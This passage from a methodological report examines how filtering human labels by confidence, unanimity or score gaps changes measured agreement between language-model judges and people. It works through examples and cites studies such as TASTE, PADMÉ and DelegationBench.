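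Models and people find only some of the same items difficult. The image classifiers studied by Singh and Pakrashi, for example, agreed on faces that divided people. The overlap can also depend on the category. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three language models assign probabilities to the categories "factual", "writer's opinion" and "mixed" for news sentences that five people had each labeled. When a model chose "factual" or "writer's opinion", a higher probability generally meant that more people had chosen the same category. There was no comparable trend when a model chose "mixed", so filtering those sentences by confidence would discard data without raising agreement much.

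### How far difficulty can raise agreement

In the two-group example, a filter can only change the share of easy items:

agreement = 52.0% + 38.5 points × share of easy items

Removing every hard item would raise agreement only to 90.5%, because the raters would still make independent mistakes on easy items. Requiring a third, equally informative rater to be confident would raise agreement from 87.8% to 89.6%, and each further rater would add less.

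Agreement can pass 90.5% if confidence also tracks correctness among items of the same difficulty. Suppose each rater is still confident on 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, but confidence now depends partly on whether the label is right:

| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 93% | 33% | 98.2% |
| Hard items | 40% | 15% | 80.0% |

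The joint filter still keeps 52.2% of the items, with the same mix of easy and hard, but agreement on them is now 94.4%. This filter is more useful than one that only sorts by difficulty, because it also removes some of the raters' mistakes on easy items.

Agreement can also exceed the limit if the raters make the same mistakes, since a shared mistake counts as a match. An evaluator cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which of these has happened. Real items are also not labeled as easy or hard, so an evaluator would have to estimate the limit from something else, such as the source or type of each item.

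### When both raters make the same mistake

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items contain a misleading cue, and both raters confidently choose the same wrong label because of it. The other 950 items have the same mix of easy and hard as before, and confidence is again unrelated to correctness within each group.

The joint filter keeps all 50 misleading items but only 496 of the other 950. Misleading items therefore make up 9.2% of the retained set, compared with 5% of the full set.

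| After the joint filter | No misleading items | 5% misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 92.6% | 84.1% |

The misleading items raise agreement by about one point and lower accuracy by more than eight points. An evaluator who treats the person's labels as the truth would underestimate the judge's accuracy by about five points in the first column and overestimate it by about five in the second. With misleading items included, the filter still raises accuracy above the 77% measured on the full set. But of the roughly 57 retained items that both raters get wrong, 50 are misleading, and an evaluator cannot find any of them by comparing the two sets of labels.

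In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) give examples of cues that mislead both people and models. They asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose between two endings for short everyday scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". In another, Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it, and both people and models tended to say, wrongly, that the wagon moves. A second group of participants often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same scenario again, and justified them, which suggests that the mistakes were more than lapses of attention.

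The strongest models shared fewer of these errors. People got 71% of the scenarios right, GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. These two models' answers resembled people's less than some weaker models' answers did. So on this kind of question, a joint filter would have fewer shared errors to concentrate if the judge were better.

People can also be confident when they are following a misleading cue. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. The experimenters deliberately included many questions whose popular answer was wrong. Confidence rose with the popularity of the chosen answer. More confident answers were more often correct on questions that most people got right, but more often incorrect on questions that most people got wrong.

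Koriat and Yehudai explain this by proposing that people from similar backgrounds share a pool of cues. To answer a question, a person draws a few cues from the pool, chooses the answer that most of them support, and feels confident if nearly all of them support it. If most of the pool supports the wrong answer, many people will choose it with confidence. On such questions, keeping only confident annotators makes the reference labels worse, and adding a second annotator with the same background is unlikely to expose the problem.

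### How often errors coincide

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that gives the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. The same arithmetic applies to any two raters. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and r is the correlation between their errors:

rate at which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

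The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the two-group example without misleading items, each rater is wrong on 19% of the full set, so independent errors would coincide on 3.6% of items. The raters' errors actually coincide on 6.55%, a correlation of 0.19. The errors are correlated because both raters make most of them on the hard items, even though they are independent within each group. Adding the 5% of misleading items raises the correlation to 0.33.

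A correlation between errors is weak evidence of a shared bias, because errors also correlate when both sides find the same items hard. Keeping only the items on which both sides are confident removes most of the hard items, where errors overlap by chance, but keeps the misleading ones, where the errors come from a shared bias.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped only slightly. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in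 same-family pairs. The correlation affects only the second term of the formula, so each model's own error rate still mattered a great deal.

The study also includes a check that needs no labels. The evaluator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a misleading cue would often lead them to do.

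Two-model comparisons also show that models can confidently make the same error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With four options per question, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, so Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong one.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
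|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The models also gave their usual answers to these questions in a large majority of repeated runs, so a filter on repeated-run confidence would have kept many of the shared errors. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Ding adds that the answer keys to some questions may be wrong, in which case the models' shared answer could be right.

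*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often on questions that both got wrong. By contrast, Studdiford and Lupyan compared models with people and found that the strongest models resembled people less. An evaluator who replaces the human side of a joint filter with a second strong model may therefore increase the number of shared errors.

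Using a different type of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialized model for making such judgments more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, meaning confident judgments that differed from the human raters' label. Both kinds of judge tended to give lower ratings than people did. Requiring both Jev and a language model to be confident would not have removed those errors, but comparing either with a person would have revealed them as disagreements. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data cannot show which were responsible.

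### The story-similarity study

In D K and Hatzel's story comparisons, GPT-5's agreement with the annotators rose from 81% overall to 97.0% where both gave their top confidence rating. Part of the increase probably comes from differences in difficulty, because some kinds of set were harder for everyone.

People had written some of the stories, and six language models had written the rest. The hardest sets asked which of two candidates, written by two different models, was closer to a reference story that neither model had written. Pooling the study's figures into two groups gives:

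| Who wrote the candidates | Sets | Annotators agree with each other | GPT-5 agrees with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models, neither the author of the reference | 36 | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Any other combination | 64 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| All sets | 100 | 86.0% | 81.0% |

Keeping only the 64 easier sets would raise GPT-5's agreement from 81% to 88.3% without using confidence. Agreement was higher still, at 92.8%, on the 69 sets to which GPT-5 gave its top confidence rating. Its confidence therefore reflected more than the split between easier and harder sets, either finer differences in difficulty or its own mistakes.

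The wording of the confidence scale favors the first explanation. The prompt told GPT-5 to give a 1 if the candidates were too similar to tell apart consistently and a 5 if the winner was explicitly closer to the reference, so its score is nearly a rating of how easy the set is. The annotators' scale was similar, but it described both 4 and 5 as strong confidence. Agreement was similar for those two ratings. Where GPT-5 gave a 5, it agreed with annotators 94.6% of the time when they gave a 4 and 97.0% when they gave a 5.

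The joint filter also had an advantage because it selected individual human judgments rather than whole sets. The two annotators disagreed on 14 sets, and GPT-5 could match only one of them on each, so its agreement over all 100 sets could not have exceeded 93%. When one annotator was sure and the other was not, the 97.0% figure includes only the sure annotator's judgment, which removes some of the disagreement between annotators from the comparison.

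One result contradicts the two-group model, which predicts more agreement when the annotator is confident. Where GPT-5 rated its confidence 4, agreement was moderate if the annotator was unsure (a 2 or 3) and close to chance if the annotator was confident (a 4 or 5). The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. GPT-5 gave less than its top rating on 31 sets, which produced 62 comparisons with an annotator. With three GPT-5 ratings and four annotator ratings, each combination has about five comparisons on average, so one changed answer could move a percentage by 20 points.

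If the pattern is real, one possible reason is that GPT-5 and the annotators were told to compare different features, so both could be confident and still disagree. GPT-5's prompt asked it to compare setting, tone and style along with plot and theme before giving an overall verdict, while the annotators' guidelines told them to ignore style and the concrete setting.

Another problem with the figures for the least confident annotators is that the paper contradicts itself. It states that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator gave a confidence of 1, but it reports 66.7% agreement for annotators who gave a 1.

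D K and Hatzel then used the confidence filter in a larger experiment without human annotators, keeping only the comparisons that GPT-5 rated 5 for confidence. When a language model had written the reference story and one candidate was by a person, GPT-5 judged the human story closer at most 3.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that stories by language models resemble one another more than stories by people do. All the trends remained when they repeated the analysis with every comparison included, so the filter did not create their main finding. The 3.9% figure, however, applies only to the comparisons with a confidence rating of 5.

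## What happens when only confident or unanimous human labels are kept

An evaluator can also filter using only the human labels, scoring the model against those that look reliable. The evaluator can ask raters how sure they are and keep the labels they are confident about, or keep only the items that every rater labeled the same way. If raters score items on a scale, the evaluator can also compare items two at a time and keep only the pairs that a rater scored far apart, such as a 5 and a 2.

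Evaluators sometimes substitute one of these filters for another. Robinson and colleagues, for example, measured confidence by agreement among raters. That substitution would probably have done little harm in Holley and colleagues' suicide-risk study, because the clinicians agreed more when they were more confident. On other tasks, the filters keep quite different items.

### Confident raters can disagree

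In *PADMÉ*, two panels of three annotators each compared 75 pairs of conversations between a simulated customer and an AI agent. For each pair, an annotator chose the better conversation on one criterion, such as friendliness, and marked the choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about twice as high on the pairs where all three annotators were certain as on the rest, but annotators still disagreed on many of the pairs where all three were certain.

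| | All three certain | At least one unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same conversation | 27 | 50 | 77 |
| Two against one | 14 | 59 | 73 |
| Total | 41 | 109 | 150 |

Keeping only the pairs on which every annotator was certain leaves 41 of the 150, including 14 on which the annotators disagreed. Keeping only the pairs on which they all agreed leaves 77, including 50 on which at least one annotator was unsure. Only 27 pairs pass both filters. The paper gives the totals, and these are the only counts that fit its alpha values.

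When two annotators were both certain about a pair, they chose the same conversation 78% of the time, compared with 61% otherwise. Certain annotators can still disagree because each may be applying a clear standard that differs from the other's. For example, one might find an explanation clear because it is short, while another might find a different one clear because it covers every step.

Unanimity has a different weakness because a small panel can agree by luck. Three people guessing at random between two options will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. With five people, this falls to a sixteenth of the time, so unanimity in a larger panel is stronger evidence that its members weren't just guessing.

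A unanimity filter keeps only items on which the raters agree, so an evaluator cannot use their labels on those items to measure how well one person's labels predict another's. If the evaluator instead filters on one rater's confidence, they can still compare that rater's labels with those of people who played no part in the selection.

### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Such proposals have no correct ranking to check against, so it uses the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

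Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research need. Four researchers read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in their feedback on the set as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

Scoring one proposal above another counts as a preference. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. The table shows how often those two agreed with the preference when both proposals were written for the same prompt, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

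| Confidence of the labeling researcher | Before discussion | After discussion | After discussion, scores at least two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) | 52% (20) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) | 45% (47) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) | 83% (18) |
| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) | 55% (85) |

Keeping only strong-confidence preferences raised agreement from 53% to 59%. With discussion but no confidence filter, agreement was 49%, about what guessing would give. Combining discussion with the filter raised agreement to 68%, and also requiring a two-point gap raised it to 83%.

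A wide score gap did little to predict agreement unless the researcher was also confident and had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, preferences with strong confidence and a two-point gap matched those of the held-out researchers in only 46% of 26 comparisons. A wide gap probably helps because scores are imprecise. If a score could easily have been a point higher or lower, a one-point difference may mean nothing, while a two-point difference is less likely to be an accident.

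Some of these differences could be due to chance. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons, and random variation could explain the difference between 59% and 68%. Pairing proposals from different prompts gives many more comparisons, although they reuse the same scores. On those pairs, agreement after discussion was 64% for strong-confidence preferences and 79% for those with a two-point gap. With the same gap, agreement was 48% for weak-confidence preferences and 56% for medium-confidence ones.

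The confidence filter removed weak- and medium-confidence preferences between proposals for the same prompt. After discussion, held-out researchers agreed with only about 44% of these preferences, no better than chance, so a model's score against them would have shown little about its judgment.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident in both ratings and scored the proposals at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Of these, 74 compare proposals from different prompts.

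For many of these pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement by drawing a held-out score for each proposal separately, often from two different people. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time on the 85 pairs that did not always tie. Their stricter check, which uses only held-out researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

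Claude Fable 5 had the best score of the 19 models tested, matching the label on 60% of the pairs. Most of the others were close to chance.

### What the 77% depends on

The confidence filter applied only to the researcher who supplied the label. The held-out scores could come from researchers with any level of confidence, so the 77% estimates how often a member of the group would agree with a confident colleague. Two confident researchers would probably agree more often, but requiring both to be confident would have left fewer pairs to compare.

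The held-out researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, whereas the models judged alone, so the 77% and 60% figures were measured under different conditions. Researchers who had only read the proposals agreed 53% of the time on the unfiltered same-prompt comparisons, but that set of comparisons was different and harder.

One researcher supplied the labels for 110 of the 166 candidate pairs. Limiting repeated proposals reduced this to 38 of the final 92, still about 40%. Doing well on TASTE therefore depends heavily on predicting one person's preferences, even though the agreement estimate also used several other people's scores.

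Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's initial preferences with the strong-confidence preferences the same researcher gave after discussion, for proposals from the same prompt. Agreement with held-out researchers rose for all seven researchers who gave any strong-confidence preferences after discussion. It rose only from 59% to 62% for the most frequent labeler, but from about 52% to 75% for the other six combined. The 75% is based on only 28 comparisons, including seven from one researcher with whom the held-out researchers agreed on all seven.

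Estimated human agreement also depends on how repeated proposals are limited. Four proposals exceeded the limit of ten, and Baig and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose which of those proposals' pairs to keep. When they made most of these choices at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

Removing every pair that contains one of those four proposals leaves 52 pairs. On these, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 56% to 40%. With so few pairs, the size of the human advantage and the ranking of the models are both uncertain.

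Limiting repeats also raised the share of pairs in which both proposals came from the same prompt, from 11% to 20%. Models matched the label less often on these pairs. When the prompt was visible, Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the pairs from different prompts but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Its explanations suggest that it often chose the proposal that answered the prompt better, although the instructions said to judge the quality of the idea. With the prompt hidden, it matched the label on 47% of the same 18 pairs.

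### How models do where people agree

A model may score low against human labels because it judges badly or because people disagree about the items. Comparing its scores at different levels of human agreement helps separate these explanations.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) made this comparison on UPHELD, a set of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Models wrote possible next lines for each dialogue, and five annotators rated how well each line matched the scriptwriter's own. A judge model then rated the lines, and the researchers measured how often its rating matched the annotators' most common one.

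| Annotators who gave the most common rating | Match, five-point scale | Match, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 75.5% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 38% | 80% |
| All 5 | 63% | 93% |

All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. Keeping only those items would make the judge look much better, but its rating on the five-point scale would still differ from the annotators' rating on 37% of those items. Disagreement among the annotators therefore cannot account for all of the judge's errors.

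The yes-or-no column is harder to interpret. When five people choose between two options, one option always gets at least three votes, so the first row must reflect votes on a different scale or items with missing votes.

Part of the rise probably comes from which lines people agree on. To check the annotators, Subasic and colleagues included some lines chosen at random and some that reworded the scriptwriter's own line, and the annotators agreed most on these two kinds. A unanimity filter would therefore keep more of the obviously bad and obviously good lines, and fewer of the ordinary model-written lines that the evaluation was meant to assess.

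In TASTE, agreement among people made less difference. The held-out researchers mostly agreed with the label on 63 of the 92 pairs, mostly disagreed with it on 16, and were evenly split or had no clear preference on the other 13.

| | Held-out researchers agree with the label (63 pairs) | Held-out researchers disagree (16 pairs) | All 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 56% | 59% |

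Keeping only the 63 pairs on which people agreed would raise Fable 5's score by four points and lower Kimi K3's by two, so noisy labels are unlikely to be the main reason these models score so low. But scores on these pairs don't measure how far the models fall short of people, because selecting pairs for human agreement guarantees a high human score.

A model's consistency across repeated runs may not show which items people disagree on. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three annotators and ten models whether an AI agent should carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or do something else, such as asking the user first. The annotators were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on seven. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on 78% of the unanimous scenarios and 81% of the split ones. Keeping only the scenarios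 where a model's answer never changed would therefore have removed similar shares of both groups.

In Nakamura and colleagues' replication of 14 political science studies, models disagreed with one another more on the texts that people disagreed about. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, but a model can answer an item the same way every time even when other models answer it differently. Disagreement between models may therefore be a better sign of an item people disagree about than inconsistency within one model.

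### What the filters leave out

The usual alternative to filtering is to average the ratings, but averages can suggest differences in quality that don't exist. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that three annotators rated from 1 to 5. An average of 3 can come from three ratings of 3 or from a 2, a 3 and a 4. Averaging also creates values, such as 1.33, that no annotator could have given.

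Hu and colleagues tested whether the in-between values mean anything by having people compare pairs of summaries with neighboring averages. When both averages were whole numbers, such as 1 and 2, the new comparisons matched the averages 88% of the time. When one was an in-between value, such as 1 and 1.33, they matched only 42% of the time. The size of the gap probably explains part of the difference, since 1 and 2 are three times as far apart as 1 and 1.33.

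Keeping only the summaries that all the annotators rated the same avoids these problems, but Hu and colleagues point out that it can leave much less data and an uneven mix of ratings, and that it makes the test worse at distinguishing good judges from mediocre ones. Two summaries that everyone rated 4 may still differ in quality, and a judge that correctly scores one above the other can lose points because the human labels are tied.

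Hu and colleagues therefore propose creating test items with a known order. A language model adds errors to a good text one at a time, and the evaluator checks whether the judge scores each version below the one before it. This tests fine distinctions without new human ratings, although a judge that detects planted errors may be worse at comparing the strengths of two sound texts.

A filter on score gaps also removes close comparisons. In TASTE, 72% of all scores were 2s and 3s, so about half of all randomly matched pairs would compare two proposals with these middling scores. The benchmark has no such pairs, because 2s and 3s are never two points apart. Every pair therefore includes a 1, a 4 or a 5. A proposal with one of these less common scores can form a qualifying pair with many others, which may explain why a few proposals appeared so often.

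Whether this loss matters depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the TASTE discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
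| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge are faults in the labels, and correcting them gives a better test. Discussion may have corrected some of them. Agreement with held-out researchers was 68% for strong-confidence preferences after discussion, compared with 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's initial scores with those of the discussion partner. But the two largest categories of disagreement, which make up 44% of the total, are differences of opinion about research. A filter that keeps only agreed items removes these along with the misreadings.

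Bad labels can be removed without keeping only the items people find easy. The labels in PADMÉ came from instructing an agent to do better in one conversation of each pair. Two judge models then removed pairs where they preferred the conversation labeled worse. Among the 150 pairs that people had annotated, this raised the labels' agreement with the human majority from 73% to 85%. The annotators' average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2.

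The first judge model removed 36 of those pairs. The human majority had supported the label on only 14 of them, so many of the removed labels were probably wrong. Still, the filter changed what the test covered, keeping 84% of the pairs about friendliness but only 52% of those about how clearly the agent communicated.

A unanimity filter can also remove the questions on which models and people differ most. In 12 of the DelegationBench scenarios, the agent proposes something the user did not ask for, such as moving a meeting when the user asked it to review a calendar for conflicts. No model chose to act in more than 22% of its runs on these scenarios, but in eight of the 12, most of the annotators would have let the agent act.

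At most three of those eight majorities can have been unanimous. The annotators cast 19 of their 36 votes on the 12 scenarios for acting. Eight majorities need at least two votes each, or 16 in total, which leaves at most three votes to make any of them unanimous. Keeping only unanimous labels would therefore remove at least five of the eight scenarios. The models' measured agreement on these 12 scenarios would rise, and the evaluator would lose most of the evidence that the models are stricter than people about unrequested actions.

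## Why rank order and exact category can move in opposite directions

On a five-point scale, people who are sure of a rating often choose a 1 or a 5, while people who are unsure may choose a 3. When ratings follow this pattern, a confidence filter removes items rated in the middle of the scale, and the remaining ratings are more spread out. Rank correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa tend to rise with this spread, but exact match does not, and it may fall if the two raters use the ends of the scale differently.

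### When a filter widens the range

In this invented example, a person and a judge model rate 100 answers from 1 to 5. Both rate the same 60 answers with high confidence and the other 40 with low confidence.

| Confidence | Person's rating | Judge's rating | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Unsure | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Unsure | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Confident | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Confident | 1 | 2 | 18 |
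| Confident | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Confident | 5 | 4 | 18 |

On the confident answers, the judge and the person always agree about whether an answer is good or bad, but the judge gives a 2 to most answers the person rated 1 and a 4 to most answers the person rated 5. On the unsure answers, both usually give a 3, and when they don't, they lean in opposite directions.

| | All 100 | Confident 60 | Unsure 40 |
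|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48% | 40% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Within one point | 84% | 100% | 60% |
| Average gap in points | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.79 | 0.90 | −1.00 |

Dropping the 40 unsure answers raises weighted kappa from 0.75 to 0.90 but lowers exact match from 48% to 40%. An evaluator who looked only at weighted kappa would conclude that the judge does better on confident answers, the opposite of the conclusion from exact match alone.

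In the formula for weighted kappa, the chance mean squared difference has a simple form:

chance mean squared difference = variance of the person's ratings + variance of the judge's ratings + (difference between their averages)²

Both raters average 3 before and after filtering, so the last term is zero. The two variances add up to 4.04 for all the answers and 6.20 for the confident ones, because the filter removes the ratings nearest the average. The observed mean squared difference also falls, from 1.00 to 0.60, because the filter removes all the two-point disagreements. The two changes contribute about equally to the rise in weighted kappa. The wider spread alone would have raised it to 0.84, and the smaller disagreements alone to 0.85.

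Exact match falls because the raters give the same rating to 60% of the unsure answers, where both tend to say 3, but to only 40% of the confident ones. The judge gave a 1 to 12 of the 30 answers the person rated 1, and a 5 to 12 of the 30 the person rated 5. If it had matched the person on more than 18 in each group, filtering would have raised exact match. If the judge had never given a 1 or a 5, filtering would have cut exact match from 24% to zero and still raised weighted kappa from 0.63 to 0.80.

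Plain kappa is higher on the full set (0.37) than on either part of it. The raters largely agree about which answers are middling and which are extreme, but this agreement raises kappa only when the set contains both kinds.

Another reason the rank correlation is higher is that the task is easier. The person's ratings of the confident answers are all 1s and 5s, so a correlation of 0.90 shows that the judge can tell very bad answers from very good ones, but not whether it can put a 3 and a 4 in the right order.

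### When a filter narrows the range

A filter can also have the opposite effect. Suppose both raters are confident mainly about good answers, and the filter keeps 50 of 100. Both raters give a 5 to 44 of these. Each rater gives a 4 to three of the other six, and the other rater gives those three a 5. The 50 excluded answers have ratings from 1 to 3. The raters match on ten answers at each of those three ratings and differ by one point on the other 20, with the differences spread evenly in both directions.

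| | All 100 | Retained 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 74% | 88% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.95 | −0.06 |

Exact match rises by 14 points, while both kappas fall to just below zero. In the retained set, each rater gives 94% of the answers a 5 and the other 6% a 4. Two raters who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would match 88.7% of the time, slightly more often than these two did. If both ratings were equally common, an 88% match would give a kappa of 0.76.

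This is the prevalence effect, in which kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always match, because one category dominates. Kappa also becomes unstable, because it depends almost entirely on the few items outside the common category. If both raters had given a 4 to the same answer once, kappa would have been 0.29. If they had done so twice, it would have been 0.65.

Correlation has a similar weakness, known as range restriction. Suppose a judge's score equals the person's score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The correlation is 0.93 if the person's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.78 if it is 1 point, and 0.53 if it is half a point. The judge's scores are equally close to the person's in all three cases, but when the range is narrow, the same errors put more items in the wrong order.

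Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a small real example of both the prevalence effect and the choice of weights. Ansari used a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", to rate 20 methods of governing AI systems that are in use. A second person independently rated seven of them. The two raters agreed on five of the seven, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two.

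| Weighting of disagreements | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| By distance | 0.63 |
| By squared distance | 0.74 |

By a common rule of thumb, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial". Ansari chose the squared weights before comparing any ratings, so could not have picked them afterwards to get the most flattering result. Ansari warns against reading much into the figure, because there are only seven items and Ansari rated five of them "currently deployable".

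Only one set of ratings fits all three kappas. In it, both raters gave three methods a 1, one a 2 and one a 3, and Ansari gave the other two a 1 while the second rater gave them a 2. If an evaluator kept only the five methods to which Ansari gave a 1, the raters would match on three of them (60%), but kappa would be zero with any of the weights. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same rating and the other does not, because the first rater's scores contain no differences for the second to match.

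### What rating studies show

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, warns that a wide range of scores increased agreement between people and judge models. The study tested whether language models' descriptions of their own behavior match what others observe. Three judge models rated 2,500 responses from 25 models on five traits, such as guardedness (how cautious a response is), and 151 people rated 300 of the responses. Contreras chose the 300 to include low, middle and high judge scores, which spread the scores more widely than a random sample would have.

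The table shows how closely people's average ratings of the 25 models correlated with the judges' average ratings.

| Trait | Judge ratings of all 2,500 responses | Judge ratings of the same 300 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The wider range only partly explains the higher figures in the last column. People rated only the 300 responses, so the middle column compares their ratings with judge ratings of a mostly different set. Comparing ratings of the same responses would tend to raise the correlation even without a wider range.

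Contreras also tried removing every human rating of "neither agree nor disagree", which made up 5% to 13% of the ratings on each trait. This is close to a filter that drops the middle of the scale, but it did not change the study's main results, which concerned how well the models' self-descriptions predicted people's ratings. On most traits that correlation was close to zero, and a wider range of ratings makes an existing relationship easier to see but cannot create one.

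In part of the *M-GATE* benchmark, a model translates English sentences into another language and back, and three judge models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Most translations score near the top. To check the judges, the researchers took 300 translations, with equal numbers from four bands of judge scores, and had three professional linguists rate them. They describe this balanced sample as a more stringent test than normal use, whereas Contreras treats a wider range as an advantage.

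Each description fits a different measure, as the agreement among the three judges shows.

| | Balanced sample | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of ratings within one point | 92% | 95% |

The judges were within one point of each other slightly less often on the balanced sample, probably because it has fewer of the near-perfect translations that are easy to rate. But their alpha was higher, as expected with a wider range of scores. The differences are small, and the two sets also differ in their mix of languages. *M-GATE* also notes that correlation between judges and linguists drops within any single score band, even when their ratings are close.

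A judge can also rank items well while scoring them quite differently from people. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated AI-written advice on ten business scenarios. They rated four qualities from 1 to 5, and the table compares the judge's ratings with the managers' averages.

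| Quality | Spearman correlation | Judge's average | Managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Keeping to the task's constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the recommendation | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

When scoring how well the ten pieces of advice kept to constraints, the judge ranked them in almost the same order as the managers did, but its scores were nearly a point and a half lower on average. Across all four qualities, only 57.5% of its 40 ratings were within one point of the managers' average. The correlations alone would not reveal that the judge was so much stricter.

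Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation for actionability to scores near the ceiling, which left little variation to rank. This explanation is incomplete, because the managers' averages were near the ceiling for all four qualities. The judge's average was unusually high only for actionability, so a narrower range in the judge's scores may have contributed. With only ten scenarios, chance could also explain much of the difference between the four correlations.

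The ceiling may also help explain why the average correlation between two managers was only 0.158. Their ratings averaged 4.58, so at least 58% were 5s, and any two managers' ratings would have had little variation in common. Averaging all 16 managers' ratings allows finer distinctions, and the judge's correlation with that average over all 40 ratings was 0.715.

None of these studies reports both rank order and exact match before and after a confidence filter, so the claim that such a filter can move them in opposite directions rests on the worked examples. The *M-GATE* figures come closest to a real case, but the researchers selected items by score rather than confidence, and for the full benchmark they reported near matches but not exact ones.

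### Ranking systems or acting on a category

Someone choosing the best of several AI systems needs a judge that ranks them correctly, and a judge that is equally strict with every system can still do that. The judges in *M-GATE* scored translations 0.21 points lower on average than the linguists did, but the same judges score every model, so the gap would not affect the ranking if it were constant across models.

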